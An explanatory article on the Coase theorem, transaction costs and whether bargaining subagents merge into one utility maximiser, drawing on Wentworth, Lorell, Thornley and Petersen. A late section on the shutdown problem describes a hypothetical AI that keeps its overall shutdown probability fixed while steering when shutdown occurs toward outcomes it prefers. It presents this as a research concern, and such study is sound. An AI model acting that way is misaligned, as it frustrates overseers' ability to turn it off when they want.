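# The Coase theorem and transaction costs inside an agent made of subagents

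## What the Coase theorem says, and what counts as a transaction cost

In economics, the Coase theorem is roughly the proposition that people who can bargain at no cost will make every mutually beneficial deal, whatever rights each of them held at the start. It is named after the economist Ronald Coase, whose examples concerned farmers, ranchers, confectioners and doctors. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists sometimes model a mind or a machine as several parts with different aims. The theorem may also help predict whether such parts will make deals until they act as one.

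### Basic terms

A subagent is a part of an agent, modelled as having its own preferences and some influence over what the whole agent does. One can model a person planning an evening as two subagents, one that favours going for a run and one that favours listening to music. Together they make up the composite agent. The model applies if the person's choices respond to both aims, even if neither part is conscious or able to speak for itself.

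An outcome is efficient when no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Vendrov and Stowers, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe it as a world in which the parties have exhausted all win-win bargains. If the person runs in silence and then goes straight to bed, the evening is inefficient, because running with headphones on would serve one part without making the other worse off. An efficient outcome need not be fair. An evening that serves only one part can be efficient if every minute given to the other would leave the first worse off.

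A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each number by the outcome's probability and adds the results to get an expected utility. If coffee has a utility of 3, tea 1 and water 0, then a coin toss between coffee and water has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent prefers it to a certain cup of tea. An agent is coherent if we can describe its behaviour as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and another to swap juice for tea ends up with the tea they started with and three pennies fewer. They are not coherent, because no utility function can rank juice above coffee, coffee above tea and tea above juice.

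Someone with incomplete preferences has no ranking for some pairs of options, which is different from considering them equally good. For example, a student may have no preference between a career in music and one in medicine, even after learning that doctors' salaries are slightly higher than she thought. If she had considered the careers equally good, the extra money would have made her prefer medicine. No single utility function can represent her preferences, because a utility function ranks every pair of options.

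The Coase theorem concerns efficiency, which is a relation among parties, while coherence is a property of the whole agent's behaviour. It therefore takes a separate argument to establish whether subagents that bargain efficiently also form a coherent agent.

### The plant and the farmer

Before Coase, economists mostly followed A. C. Pigou on pollution. They held that if a factory's smoke harms the neighbours, the state should make the owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke, or keep the factory out of the district. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that these remedies often lead to undesirable results, and that the parties don't need them when bargaining costs nothing.

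In *Non-welfarism in the Early Debates over the Coase Theorem*, the historian of economics Steven Medema (2021) illustrates the argument with a chemical plant that dumps waste into a river from which a farmer draws irrigation water. Filtering the waste would cost the plant $100, and another water supply would cost the farmer $200. One of them has to bear a cost, and filtering is cheaper.

If the law makes the plant liable for damage, its owners will install a $100 filter rather than pay $200 in compensation. If the plant instead has the right to pollute, the farmer would pay up to $200 to avoid the damage, and the owners would install the filter for anything above $100. A payment of $150, for example, would leave each side $50 better off than without a deal, so the plant filters in this case too.

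| Who holds the right | What the plant does | Plant | Farmer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer (the plant is liable) | Filters | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Plant, with a deal at $150 | Filters | +$50 | −$150 | −$100 |
| Plant, with no deal | Dumps | $0 | −$200 | −$200 |

At that price the right is worth $150 to whoever has it, so the two sides have good reason to fight over it in court, even though the river ends up in the same state whoever wins.

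The parties settle on the cheaper remedy, even if that leaves the water dirty. If the costs were reversed, with filtering at $200 and the new supply at $100, the plant would keep dumping under either rule. A liable plant would pay the farmer $100 rather than filter, and a farmer with no right to clean water would offer at most $100 for a $200 filter.

Coase's main example shows why the legal rule does not affect how resources are used. A rancher's cattle stray on to a neighbouring farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the third steer costs $3 in damages. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it, so keeping it means giving up $3, which is as much a cost as paying damages. Under both rules the rancher keeps the steer only if it earns enough to cover that $3 along with its other costs.

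Bargaining can also lead to solutions that the liability rule doesn't specify. In a variant of the example, the farmer makes a $2 profit each year from a piece of land on which the cattle do $3 of damage. A liable rancher can offer the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land uncultivated, which leaves both better off.

These examples rest on the claim that harm is reciprocal. Dumping harms the farmer, but banning it harms the plant. Coase discussed an English court case in which a confectioner had used a mortar and pestle in the same spot for more than sixty years. A doctor then built a consulting room against the kitchen, and the noise made it impossible to listen to patients' chests. The court sided with the doctor. Coase argued that both men caused the damage, since the noise had troubled nobody before the consulting room was built, and that the economic question was which activity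 was worth more.

Many economists disliked this. E. J. Mishan, whom Medema describes as the strongest voice among the critics, accepted that polluter and victim are on a par in terms of efficiency but denied that they have to be on a par ethically. That objection has less force between the parts of one agent, because it is harder to say who has wronged whom. Suppose one subagent favours working late and another favours sleep. On Coase's view, each harms the other by getting its way, and deciding that one is the real self and the other an intruder does not settle what the person should do tonight.

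### Two claims and what they assume

Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims in Coase's 1960 argument. The efficiency claim is that free bargaining leads to an efficient outcome. The invariance claim is that it leads to the same outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Not all writers on the theorem make both claims. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, compare a range of published statements and distinguish a strong version, which makes both claims, from a weak version, which claims only efficiency.

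If only the efficiency claim holds for a composite agent, its subagents will take every opportunity for mutual gain, but what they do together may still depend on which of them started in control. If invariance also holds, initial control affects only who has to compensate whom.

Both claims need assumptions, several of which Coase left unstated. The parties must have clear entitlements, which are initial rights to decide something or to block it. Until it is clear whether the plant may dump, neither side knows who should pay. The parties must also know each other's preferences, since otherwise a farmer might bluff about the price of water and lose a deal worth making. Bargaining must cost nothing. Deals must be binding, or the plant could keep dumping after the farmer paid it $150 to stop.

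Invariance also requires that there be no wealth effects, meaning that holding the right must not make a party so much richer that it wants different things. Medema's formal statement ensures this with a condition on utility functions that roughly amounts to transferable utility, where one party can pass value to another at a constant rate. Firms that bargain over profits come close to meeting this condition because they can pay in money. Subagents have no obvious currency. Time or control over later choices might partly serve as one, but an hour of control may not be worth the same to the subagent that gives it up as to the one that receives it.

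Threats are a further complication. Coase recognized that a rancher might enlarge the herd just to extract a bigger payment for shrinking it again, but he treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that leave the final result unchanged. Stanislaw Wellisz objected in 1964, as Medema recounts, that on this reasoning any activity can be made profitable if it annoys someone enough. The theorem's defenders replied that threats reduce efficiency only if people spend resources on making them. Subagents plausibly would, because a subagent that won concessions by being disruptive would have a reason to disrupt, and the disruption would use up time that the whole agent could have spent on something else.

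Coase did not set out to prove a theorem. The bargaining result fills 14 of his article's 44 pages, and the economist George Stigler named it the Coase theorem in the 1966 edition of his textbook *The Theory of Price*. Stigler had been present one evening when Coase defended the idea to a sceptical group of Chicago economists. He later said that the group voted twenty to one for Pigou at the start and unanimously for Coase at the end. According to Medema, nobody actually voted, though Coase thought the story was true to the mood. Dozens of versions of the theorem have appeared since, some of them inconsistent with others.

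Medema treats the theorem as a benchmark that describes what follows under ideal conditions no real situation meets. He denies that it is a prediction or a policy tool. On this reading, the theorem gives no reason to expect the parts of a real mind to agree, but it can help diagnose why they don't. If they fail to agree, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false of them, and one can ask which.

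If there were no transaction costs, people would complete every bargain instantly, and no harmful side effect would last long enough for anyone to notice it. The choice of institution would not matter either. Medema cites Kenneth Arrow's observation that under these conditions markets lose their superiority over central planning. Likewise, a composite agent whose parts could bargain without transaction costs would do equally well with negotiation, a central authority or a system of internal prices. The reasons for preferring one of these to another all come from transaction costs.

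### The costs of making a deal

Most of Coase's article is about a world in which deals are costly. Coase wrote that people carrying out a market transaction have to find out whom to deal with, tell them that they want to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that the other side keeps to it. Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, grouped the costs of these steps by the phases of an exchange. The parties incur search and information costs as they look for each other, bargaining and decision costs as they settle terms, and policing and enforcement costs once they have agreed. In 1982 the economist Yoram Barzel drew attention to measurement, the effort buyers and sellers put into establishing the quantity and quality of what they exchange.

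These costs do not depend on money or a market. Take a delivery robot with one subagent that favours speed and another that favours saving battery charge. Search is the computation needed to find a route good enough for both, which may be substantial if there are many routes. Bargaining takes time, during which the robot stands still. Suppose the subagents agree to prioritise speed today and battery charge tomorrow. Measurement then means estimating how much charge the robot used today by hurrying, rather than because of hills and traffic. Enforcement requires a process to store the agreement and check tomorrow's route against it.

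In a person, the scarce resource is often attention. Someone who has resolved to write until noon and then rest bears a policing cost, because keeping track of the time all morning takes attention away from the writing and makes it worse.

Whether interference between subagents also counts as a transaction cost depends on the definition. Allen (1999), in *Transaction Costs*, found two rival definitions in the literature. The narrower one covers the costs of trading across a market. The broader one, which Allen himself put forward, covers the costs of establishing and maintaining property rights, so it includes a lock on the door as well as the fee for a contract. A subagent that favours checking messages may never bargain with one that favours writing. It can keep interrupting instead, and the person then spends effort keeping it out by putting the phone in another room. Only the broad definition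 counts that effort, which could make up most of the transaction costs in an agent with badly defined internal entitlements.

Once deals are costly, it matters again who holds the right at the start. In the river example, suppose that negotiation between the plant and the farmer would cost $120 in time and lawyers, but a deal would be worth only $100 to the two of them together. If the plant holds the right to pollute, they will make no deal, the plant will pollute, and the farmer will pay $200 for water. If the plant is liable, it will filter for $100 without negotiating. Coase concluded more generally that, where transactions are costly, one arrangement of rights may produce more value than another, and the parties may be unable to correct a bad one. By the same logic, an agent whose parts face transaction costs could do well or badly depending on which part is in charge by default. It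 might also avoid bargaining altogether, much as a firm replaces contracts with a manager's orders in Coase's 1937 account.

### Is the theorem a tautology?

If anything that prevents a deal counts as a transaction cost, the theorem cannot be false. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this point in 1968, in a passage that Dahlman quotes. By definition, resources are misallocated when some change would let the winners compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Rational people who can bargain without transaction costs will make that change, so no misallocation can last. Calabresi called this statement tautological. Vendrov and Stowers quote a very broad definition of transaction costs, "anything that gets in the way of signing contracts between willing participants", and concede that it makes the theorem "somewhat trivial".

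If we apply the broad definition to a mind, no behaviour would count against the theory. Suppose a person resolves every January to exercise and gives up by March. One could say that the relevant subagents faced high transaction costs, but if the person had kept going, one could have said that the costs were low.

Dahlman reached a similar difficulty by a different argument. If smoke from a steel mill dirties the washing at a nearby laundry, and an agreement with the mill would cost more than clean linen is worth, the laundry does best to put up with the smoke. The laundry's owner misses a gain only by overestimating the cost of an agreement, and even then the choice is sensible given the information the owner has. Once we take transaction costs as given, whatever exists looks optimal. Even an agent in permanent conflict with itself would count as efficient, provided that the transaction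 costs of ending the conflict exceeded the benefit. Anyone who calls a set of subagents efficient therefore has to say whether they are counting the cost of bargaining.

If transaction costs are defined more narrowly, to cover only meetings and paperwork, the theorem is false, because people without any such costs may still bluff and hold out. Medema accepts the broad definition, on which zero transaction costs imply that everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else. He answers the complaint that this makes the theorem a tautology by saying that all provable theorems are tautologies, and that Coase's is no more of one than the other famous theorems of economics. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it does little to explain why a particular agent's parts failed to agree.

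To test an explanation based on transaction costs, one has to specify the costs independently of the outcome. Dahlman's grouping into search, bargaining and enforcement is a good start, because an observer can look for these activities without knowing whether they led to a deal. One could count the plans a machine compares, or time how long a person deliberates, and predict more internal deals as these activities take less effort. If the effort falls and the number of deals does not rise, the explanation was wrong. Dahlman then combined all three types into one, losses due to imperfect information. This seems less useful for testing, because one can trace almost any failed bargain to something that somebody did not know.

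Schlag (2013), in *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem*, criticises the Chicago school of law and economics, which advises judges and officials to shape legal rules so as to economise on transaction costs. He argues that the school has no theory that can tell transaction costs apart from ordinary production costs. Without one, it cannot say when saving on transaction costs improves efficiency, and its advice amounts to subsidising some markets and penalising others on criteria that are opaque at best. Dahlman had noticed part of this problem decades earlier. A transaction cost that takes a fixed share of whatever people trade works just like a transport cost, and a fixed cost of setting up a deal works just like the fixed cost of running a firm.

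The distinction is even less clear within a single agent. When the robot compares a fast route with a frugal one, the same computation finds the best route and settles the dispute between its two subagents, and no part of it is labeled "negotiation". Schlag's objection therefore applies most strongly to claims that an agent wastes resources on internal bargaining, since anyone making that claim would have to show how much of the bargaining was not simply thinking. The objection is less of a problem for experiments. A researcher who doubles the number of messages that two components may exchange, and finds that they agree more often, has learned something about the cost of agreement without first deciding what kind of cost it was.

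## The view that subagents will contract into a single utility maximiser

Subagents that bargain efficiently don't have to form a coherent agent, but according to one argument they usually will. If the joint behaviour of several subagents fits no single utility function, they are probably passing up deals that all of them would welcome. Once they make those deals, they act as one utility maximiser. The argument began as a reply to an essay that favoured modelling minds as committees of subagents rather than as single utility functions.

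### A committee that nobody can exploit

A common reason for modelling capable agents as utility maximisers is that any other agent wastes resources, as the person who kept paying to swap drinks did. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described an exception in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example agent prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to a plain one, and a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with only one. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

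The agent is not indifferent, because an indifferent agent would swap in either direction for free. No utility function over toppings fits its behaviour, yet nobody can exploit it. Wentworth modelled the agent as a committee of two members, each with a veto. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom. Every swap the committee accepts makes at least one member better off and neither worse off, so no series of swaps can bring it back to its original pizza with less money.

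Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences. For a two-member committee, each pizza is a point on a graph, with one member's utility on each axis. The committee swaps one pizza for another only if neither member loses utility. Some preferences need more axes, and the smallest number that works is called the order dimension. An agent with an order dimension of one has an ordinary utility function.

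Markets were Wentworth's main example of an efficient system with no utility function. Traders don't give their wealth to each other, so a market's response to an offer depends on which traders got rich earlier. Wentworth guessed that people are similar, and that a complete scan of a human brain would probably reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other. The essay left out uncertainty, which turned out to be important.

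Economists use a formal version of the veto rule. In *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018), a person leaves the status quo only for something they strictly prefer, and then picks an option that no other available option beats. The paper cites a result by Michael Mandler that in simple settings this rule does not lead to dominated outcomes, which are worse than another outcome the person could have had. The rule works less well when accepting one offer makes another available.

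### Deals that a veto blocks

An agent can be impossible to exploit and still miss gains. Wentworth made this point in a conversation with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with an example of two traders, Alice and Bob. In one trade, Alice would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In another, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Each of them vetoes the trade in which they would lose something. Wentworth concluded that a group of agents does not in general behave like a single agent. Soares replied that capable traders would accept both trades. Bob would then have as many mushrooms as before, and Alice would have two more peppers, one of which she could give to Bob.

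Soares expected capable parties to go to some trouble to arrange side payments like this, because they want the peppers. They could often manage without side payments by agreeing in advance. Suppose a coin toss will either give Alice $1,000,000 and cost Bob $1, or give Bob $1,000,000 and cost Alice $1. The loser will have a reason to use the veto once the coin has landed, so before the toss both would rather promise to accept the result.

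Soares granted that many existing systems are bad at taking such gains, so the argument applies mainly to capable subagents. He also granted that utility functions alone don't determine which deal the parties make, and that the parties need some shared idea of a fair split.

Chambers and Melkonyan found that incomplete preferences can create opportunities for trade. They consider people who are unsure how likely each state of the world is, and who prefer one option to another only if it is better on every set of probabilities they take seriously. Such a person is a kind of committee, with one member for each set of probabilities. Suppose two farmers with the same land and tastes must prepare for either drought or rain. Neither plan is better on every set of probabilities, so one farmer may irrigate while the other does not.

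The irrigating farmer might then be able to give up one sack of grain in a dry year for two extra sacks in a wet year, while the other farmer could give up one wet-year sack for two dry-year sacks. If both make the change, together they have one more sack whatever the weather, and they can share it. This supports Soares, since the farmers can gain by trading despite the gaps in their preferences. But they don't have to decide how likely drought is to make this trade, so one profitable trade doesn't show that anybody's preferences have become complete.

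### The pizza contract

Wentworth and David Lorell made the case for unification in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Their example again uses pizza, but this time both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom. In a simple numerical version, one subagent loves anchovy and the other hates it.

| Topping | Anchovy-lover's utility | Anchovy-hater's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 2 |
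| Anchovy | 3 | 0 |

Each has a veto, so they respond to offers as follows.

| Swap on offer | Anchovy-lover | Anchovy-hater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for anchovy | +2 | −1 | The hater vetoes |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | −1 | +2 | The lover vetoes |
| Mushroom for pepperoni | +1 | +1 | Both accept |

Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza, and a waiter will offer to swap it for anchovy and then to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The subagent that hates anchovy vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps the mushroom pizza, although both subagents would rather have pepperoni. Both would do better if they agreed beforehand to accept both swaps. The anchovy hater would lose 1 unit and then gain 2, while the anchovy lover would gain 2 units and then lose 1.

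A good contract is harder to find when the offers come on different evenings. For example, on 60% of evenings the agent might get a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy. On 20% it gets an anchovy pizza and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. On the remaining 20% there is no pizza.

If the subagents accept every offer, the lover gains an average of 1 unit per evening (0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1), but the hater loses 0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they accept only the pepperoni, the lover loses 0.2, and if they accept only the anchovy, the hater loses 0.6. No contract that gives a fixed answer to each kind of offer makes both better off.

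A randomised contract works. The subagents can agree to accept every offer of pepperoni, and to roll a die when offered anchovy and accept it one time in three.

| How the evening ends | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 60% | 40% |
| Anchovy | 20% | 20% |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 20% |
| No pizza | 20% | 20% |

They eat anchovy as often as before, but on a fifth of evenings they have pepperoni instead of mushroom. Each gains 0.2 units on average. Over many evenings they could accept every third offer of anchovy instead of rolling a die, but for a single-evening contract they need some source of chance.

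The figure of one in three was chosen to keep the chance of eating anchovy at its original 20%. Suppose they accept all the pepperoni. If they then refuse all the anchovy on offer, they never eat it, and if they accept it all, they eat it on 60% of evenings. As they raise the probability of accepting from 0 to 1, the chance of eating anchovy rises continuously from 0% to 60%, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal 20% at some point.

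In this example, the probability is one third, since a third of 60% is 20%. The theorem is useful in messier cases, where accepting one offer affects which offers come later. The subagents only need to know that one extreme policy gives too little anchovy and another gives too much. If accepting every offer still gave too little anchovy, they could refuse some of the pepperoni.

Nobody has to know how strongly the others feel about anchovy. The contract's only overall effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which everyone prefers. Probability thus partly serves the purpose that money served for the chemical plant and the farmer, which helps because subagents have no obvious currency.

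### When a gap in preferences matters

The contract works because the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but does not rank anchovy against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. The student choosing between music and medicine shows the same pattern, because a higher salary makes medicine more attractive to her without settling the choice.

Without strong incompleteness, a missing preference behaves like a tie. Suppose an agent does not rank tea against coffee, or coffee against juice. Then it cannot prefer juice to tea, because coffee would be unranked against both and the preferences would be strongly incomplete. So the unranked options form a group. Now suppose the agent prefers lemonade to tea. For the same reason, it must also rank lemonade against coffee. It cannot prefer coffee to lemonade, because then it would prefer coffee to tea. So it prefers lemonade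 to coffee, and likewise to everything else in the group.

If there are finitely many options, one can therefore rank the groups and give each a number, which produces a utility function. The agent may still tend to keep what it has when offered something else from the same group. This does not make it worse off, because the utility function counts the two as equally good.

### Why an efficient agent maximises a weighted sum

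The pizza contract is an instance of a general result. If subagents share the same beliefs and can choose policies by lottery, any efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities it gives to two subagents. A lottery between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so the set of available points is convex. An efficient policy lies on the upper-right edge of this set, since otherwise both subagents could do better. Because the set is convex, some straight line touches it at that point and has the rest of the set on one side. The slope of the line gives a weight for each subagent, and no available policy has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities than the efficient one. Neither weight is negative, though one may be zero.

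An efficient policy maximises w₁E[u₁] + w₂E[u₂], where u₁ and u₂ are the subagents' utility functions, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and E stands for expected value. If both subagents use the same probabilities, this equals E[w₁u₁ + w₂u₂], the expected value of a single utility function, so the composite agent is coherent. If their probabilities differ, the two expectations cannot be combined in this way.

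For the pizza contract, the weights are 1 for the anchovy-lover and 2 for the anchovy-hater. The combined utilities are 3 for mushroom (1 + 2 × 1), 3 for anchovy (3 + 2 × 0) and 6 for pepperoni (2 + 2 × 2). The composite agent is now indifferent between mushroom and anchovy and prefers pepperoni to both, so its ranking, which used to have gaps, is complete.

The ranking does not explain why the subagents accept the anchovy one time in three, because mushroom and anchovy are tied and any other rate would give the same weighted sum. Both subagents gain from any rate between one in six and two in three. The lover wants a higher rate and the hater wants a lower one, so the rate they settle on depends on how they bargain.

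The starting entitlements also matter. If the anchovy-lover had complete control from the start, the agent would take all the anchovy and refuse all the pepperoni. This is also efficient, but it maximises a sum that gives the hater zero weight. The efficiency claim holds because free bargaining produces a coherent agent in both cases, but the invariance claim fails because the two agents differ.

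Lotteries are essential to the result. Suppose an evening of running gives two subagents utilities of 3 and 0, an evening of music gives them 0 and 3, and a half-hearted mixture gives them 1 each. Without lotteries, the mixture is efficient, because switching to running or music makes one of them worse off. But no weighting of their utilities would select it, because the favourite evening of the subagent with more weight always has a higher weighted sum. If they can toss a coin between running and music, each expects a utility of 1.5, so the mixture is no longer efficient.

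### What a contract has to be worth

If a contract moves probability q from mushroom to pepperoni, each subagent's expected gain is q units, because each likes pepperoni 1 unit more than mushroom. If contracting is costly, a subagent will sign only if q exceeds its own cost. When q is 0.2, both would sign if their costs were 0.1 and 0.15, but if either had a cost of 0.25, there would be no contract and the gap in their preferences would remain.

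Changing how often the subagents accept anchovy can compensate the one with the higher transaction cost. Suppose signing costs the lover 0.3 units and the hater 0.1. The one-in-three contract fails because the lover gains only 0.2, which is less than the cost of signing. If they accept the anchovy 45% of the time, the lover gains 0.34 and the hater 0.13, so both gain slightly more than signing costs them. To find this contract, they must know how strongly each of them feels, which they didn't need to know for the one-in-three contract.

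A contract is also more worthwhile when the conflict recurs. If each subagent loses 5 units by signing but the contract then lasts indefinitely, the gains make up for that loss after 25 evenings. One would therefore expect subagents to settle frequent conflicts and leave rare ones alone, making the whole agent coherent about frequent choices, such as lunch, but not about rare ones, such as emigration. All this assumes that somebody can find the contract and that it binds once signed.

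A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay commented that an agent may prefer not to complete its preferences. For example, a person might value being open to both music and medicine, and dislike having a fixed exchange rate between them. If we count that dislike as part of the cost of signing, the threshold works as before. But this explanation is circular unless there is evidence of the dislike other than the missing contract.

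Another comment was that a randomised contract can still miss sure gains. Suppose the subagents have agreed to accept anchovy with probability one third, and one evening the waiter announces that anyone who takes the anchovy may swap it for pepperoni. If they stick to the contract, they have a two-in-three chance of ending up with mushroom, although they could have been sure of pepperoni. They could add a clause for this offer. With a clause for every possible sequence of offers, they would never miss a sure gain, but writing such a contract would take a lot of work.

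Irreversible choices also limit what contracts can do. After ten years of training as a musician, a person can't swap the career for medicine, so no later trade would make up for a sacrifice now. Soares's coin toss suggests that the subagents can insure each other before the choice, but this works only if they see the choice coming.

### Looking ahead without completing preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid sure losses. Many arguments for the opposite view use money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as one showing that agents who violate the requirement would, in some situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they faced.

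*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines a money pump for incomplete preferences. In the student's case, she is first offered well-paid medicine. If she declines, she can choose between music and medicine at slightly lower pay. She might decline because she doesn't prefer well-paid medicine to music, then take the lower-paid medical job because she doesn't prefer music to that either. She would end up with a worse version of what she turned down.

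She does not have to do this. She can follow the Caprice Rule, which is never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has declined the well-paid job in medicine, so she rules out the lower-paid one and takes up music. This does not go against any of her preferences, because she never preferred the lower-paid job to music.

Thornley proved that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what is coming and can plan for it. Such an agent declines an option only if the later choice includes at least one outcome that isn't worse than that option. Suppose the rule excludes lower-paid medicine and leaves only music. If she preferred lower-paid medicine to music, music would also be worse than the well-paid job. Both outcomes would then be worse than the job she declined, so she wouldn't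 have declined it.

Wentworth and Lorell replied that an agent following the rule gradually completes its preferences. Each time the student turns something down, the rule settles more of her later choices, and after enough refusals she might look just like someone with a complete ranking. In the comments on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* (2023), Thornley grants that agents who stick to a plan to avoid money pumps act as if they had completed their preferences, but he adds that they may lack some of what usually comes with a preference. For example, the student may reliably choose music over the lower-paid job without being willing to pay anything to improve her chances of a career in music.

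Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent compares whole plans. It may choose any plan that is acceptable at the time, as long as no other such plan was strictly better at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents who plan ahead with this rule are invulnerable even when they are uncertain what will happen.

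Faced with the waiter's two swaps, an agent that follows Petersen's rule sees that it can end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni, and it rules out mushroom because pepperoni is better. So it accepts the anchovy, and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. In Petersen's view, Wentworth and Lorell reached their conclusion only because they assumed an agent that looks one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

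A commenter objected that the agent now reliably takes anchovy over mushroom, two options it supposedly does not rank. Petersen answered that the final choice between anchovy and pepperoni remains open. Wentworth objected more broadly that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, completion still happens under the rule, but all of it happens at the start.

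Petersen replied that one shouldn't infer a preference from a single choice. An agent that picks anchovy today may pick pepperoni from the same menu tomorrow. It isn't necessarily indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would always choose anchovy with a free drink over pepperoni, and this one may not. He illustrates this with a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, one can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off in the other direction.

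If the agent can randomise among plans, any efficient plan it picks maximises some weighted sum of its subagents' utilities, so Wentworth is right about its behaviour once it has a plan. Petersen is right that nothing in the agent's preferences determines the weights beforehand. The agent might use different weights if it faced the same choices again, so its behaviour may look incoherent over many runs even though it looks coherent in each one.

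Choices that the agent did not foresee leave more room for incompleteness. Petersen proved that if such choices bring no new outcomes, his rule never narrows the set of outcomes the agent may pick. If they do, the rule can narrow the set, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a traveller can rank beach holidays against each other and mountain holidays against each other, but cannot compare a beach holiday with a mountain one. The rule may rule out all but the best holiday of each kind, but it will never settle which of those two to choose. The result assumes that preferences and comparability are transitive, and does not cover chance events.

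### Recent exchanges and the case of separate subagents

Thornley is interested in incomplete preferences because he wants to know how to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to give anything up to get either. He argues that money pumps give such agents no reason to complete their preferences, because they can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, since it lets past events affect which option one chooses, but Thornley replies that for his purposes it only has to be possible.

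He also drops the assumption that an agent without a preference keeps what it has. His agents choose at random instead, partly because some sets of options have no obvious status quo. This removes the veto rule that the pizza example depends on, so his agents don't start from the position that Wentworth and Lorell's subagents would bargain from.

A contract like the one for pizza would be a problem for a shutdown button. In the comments on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, one reader describes an AI that keeps the overall probability of shutdown constant but changes the circumstances in which it happens to get outcomes it prefers. Another points out that the AI would then sometimes be shut down when people wanted it running, and sometimes keep running when they wanted it off.

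*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) restates the argument that an agent can avoid exploitation by following a rule about its own history, without having preferences over every state of the world. The essay also points out that utility functions can cover actions and histories as well as outcomes. Allowing this makes it easier for subagents to count as a single utility maximiser, but the label is then less informative, because even a robot that only twitches maximises some function of its history. The claim that subagents will become a utility maximiser is therefore substantial only if the utility function is about outcomes such as pizzas or careers.

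In the comments on his own post, Petersen concedes that his theorems concern a single agent with incomplete preferences, and that a group of subagents is different. In the pizza example, a single agent that follows his rule may accept every offer of anchovy and pepperoni, because no other plan is better for both sets of tastes. Two subagents with vetoes would not agree to that, because it leaves the anchovy-hater worse off than having no contract. They have separate interests to protect and a reason to look for terms that benefit both. Petersen therefore called collusion between subagents the "major initial hurdle" for anyone who hopes to use them to build an agent whose preferences stay incomplete.

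## The view that free bargaining still leaves limits

The pizza contract worked under favourable conditions, with only two subagents who each had a veto, agreed on the probabilities, and wanted more pepperoni. If conditions like these fail, costless bargaining may not produce one stable, coherent agent. The agent's behaviour may depend on which subagent starts in control, its plans may never settle, its subagents may not join the negotiation, or its priorities may shift as events unfold.

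### Nothing to pay with

Suppose a person has one free hour in the evening. One subagent wants to spend it reading, the other wants to spend it at the gym, and neither cares about anything else. If the reading subagent holds the entitlement to the hour, the person reads, because the exercise subagent has nothing to offer in exchange. If the exercise subagent holds it, the person goes to the gym for the same reason. Both outcomes are efficient, because no trade could benefit both subagents. But the outcome depends entirely on who holds the entitlement, so the invariance claim fails.

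A second issue to bargain over can partly replace money. Suppose the person can commute by bus, which leaves time to read, or on foot, which counts as exercise. Each subagent gains the following from getting its way.

| | Reading subagent | Exercise subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Free hour | 2 | 5 |
| Commute | 5 | 2 |

If the reading subagent controls the free hour and the exercise subagent controls the commute, each gets 2. Both would rather swap. The person then takes the bus and goes to the gym in the evening, and each subagent gets 5. If the reading subagent starts with the commute and the exercise subagent with the free hour, they already have this outcome and no reason to trade. Nobody has to compare one subagent's 5 with the other's, because each looks only at its own column.

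The swap is impossible if one subagent controls both decisions. A reading subagent that controls both gets 7, and any concession would leave it worse off because it would get nothing in return. If the numbers were dollars that the subagents could pay each other, the exercise subagent would offer between $2 and $5 for the hour. The person would then take the bus and go to the gym regardless of which subagent had control at the start.

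The dollar version has transferable utility, meaning that one can scale the parties' utilities so that every efficient deal gives the same total, which the parties can divide as they like. In the simplest case, each party's utility is the value it places on the outcome plus the money it holds. The initial entitlement then affects only how much money each party ends up with, as with the plant and the farmer.

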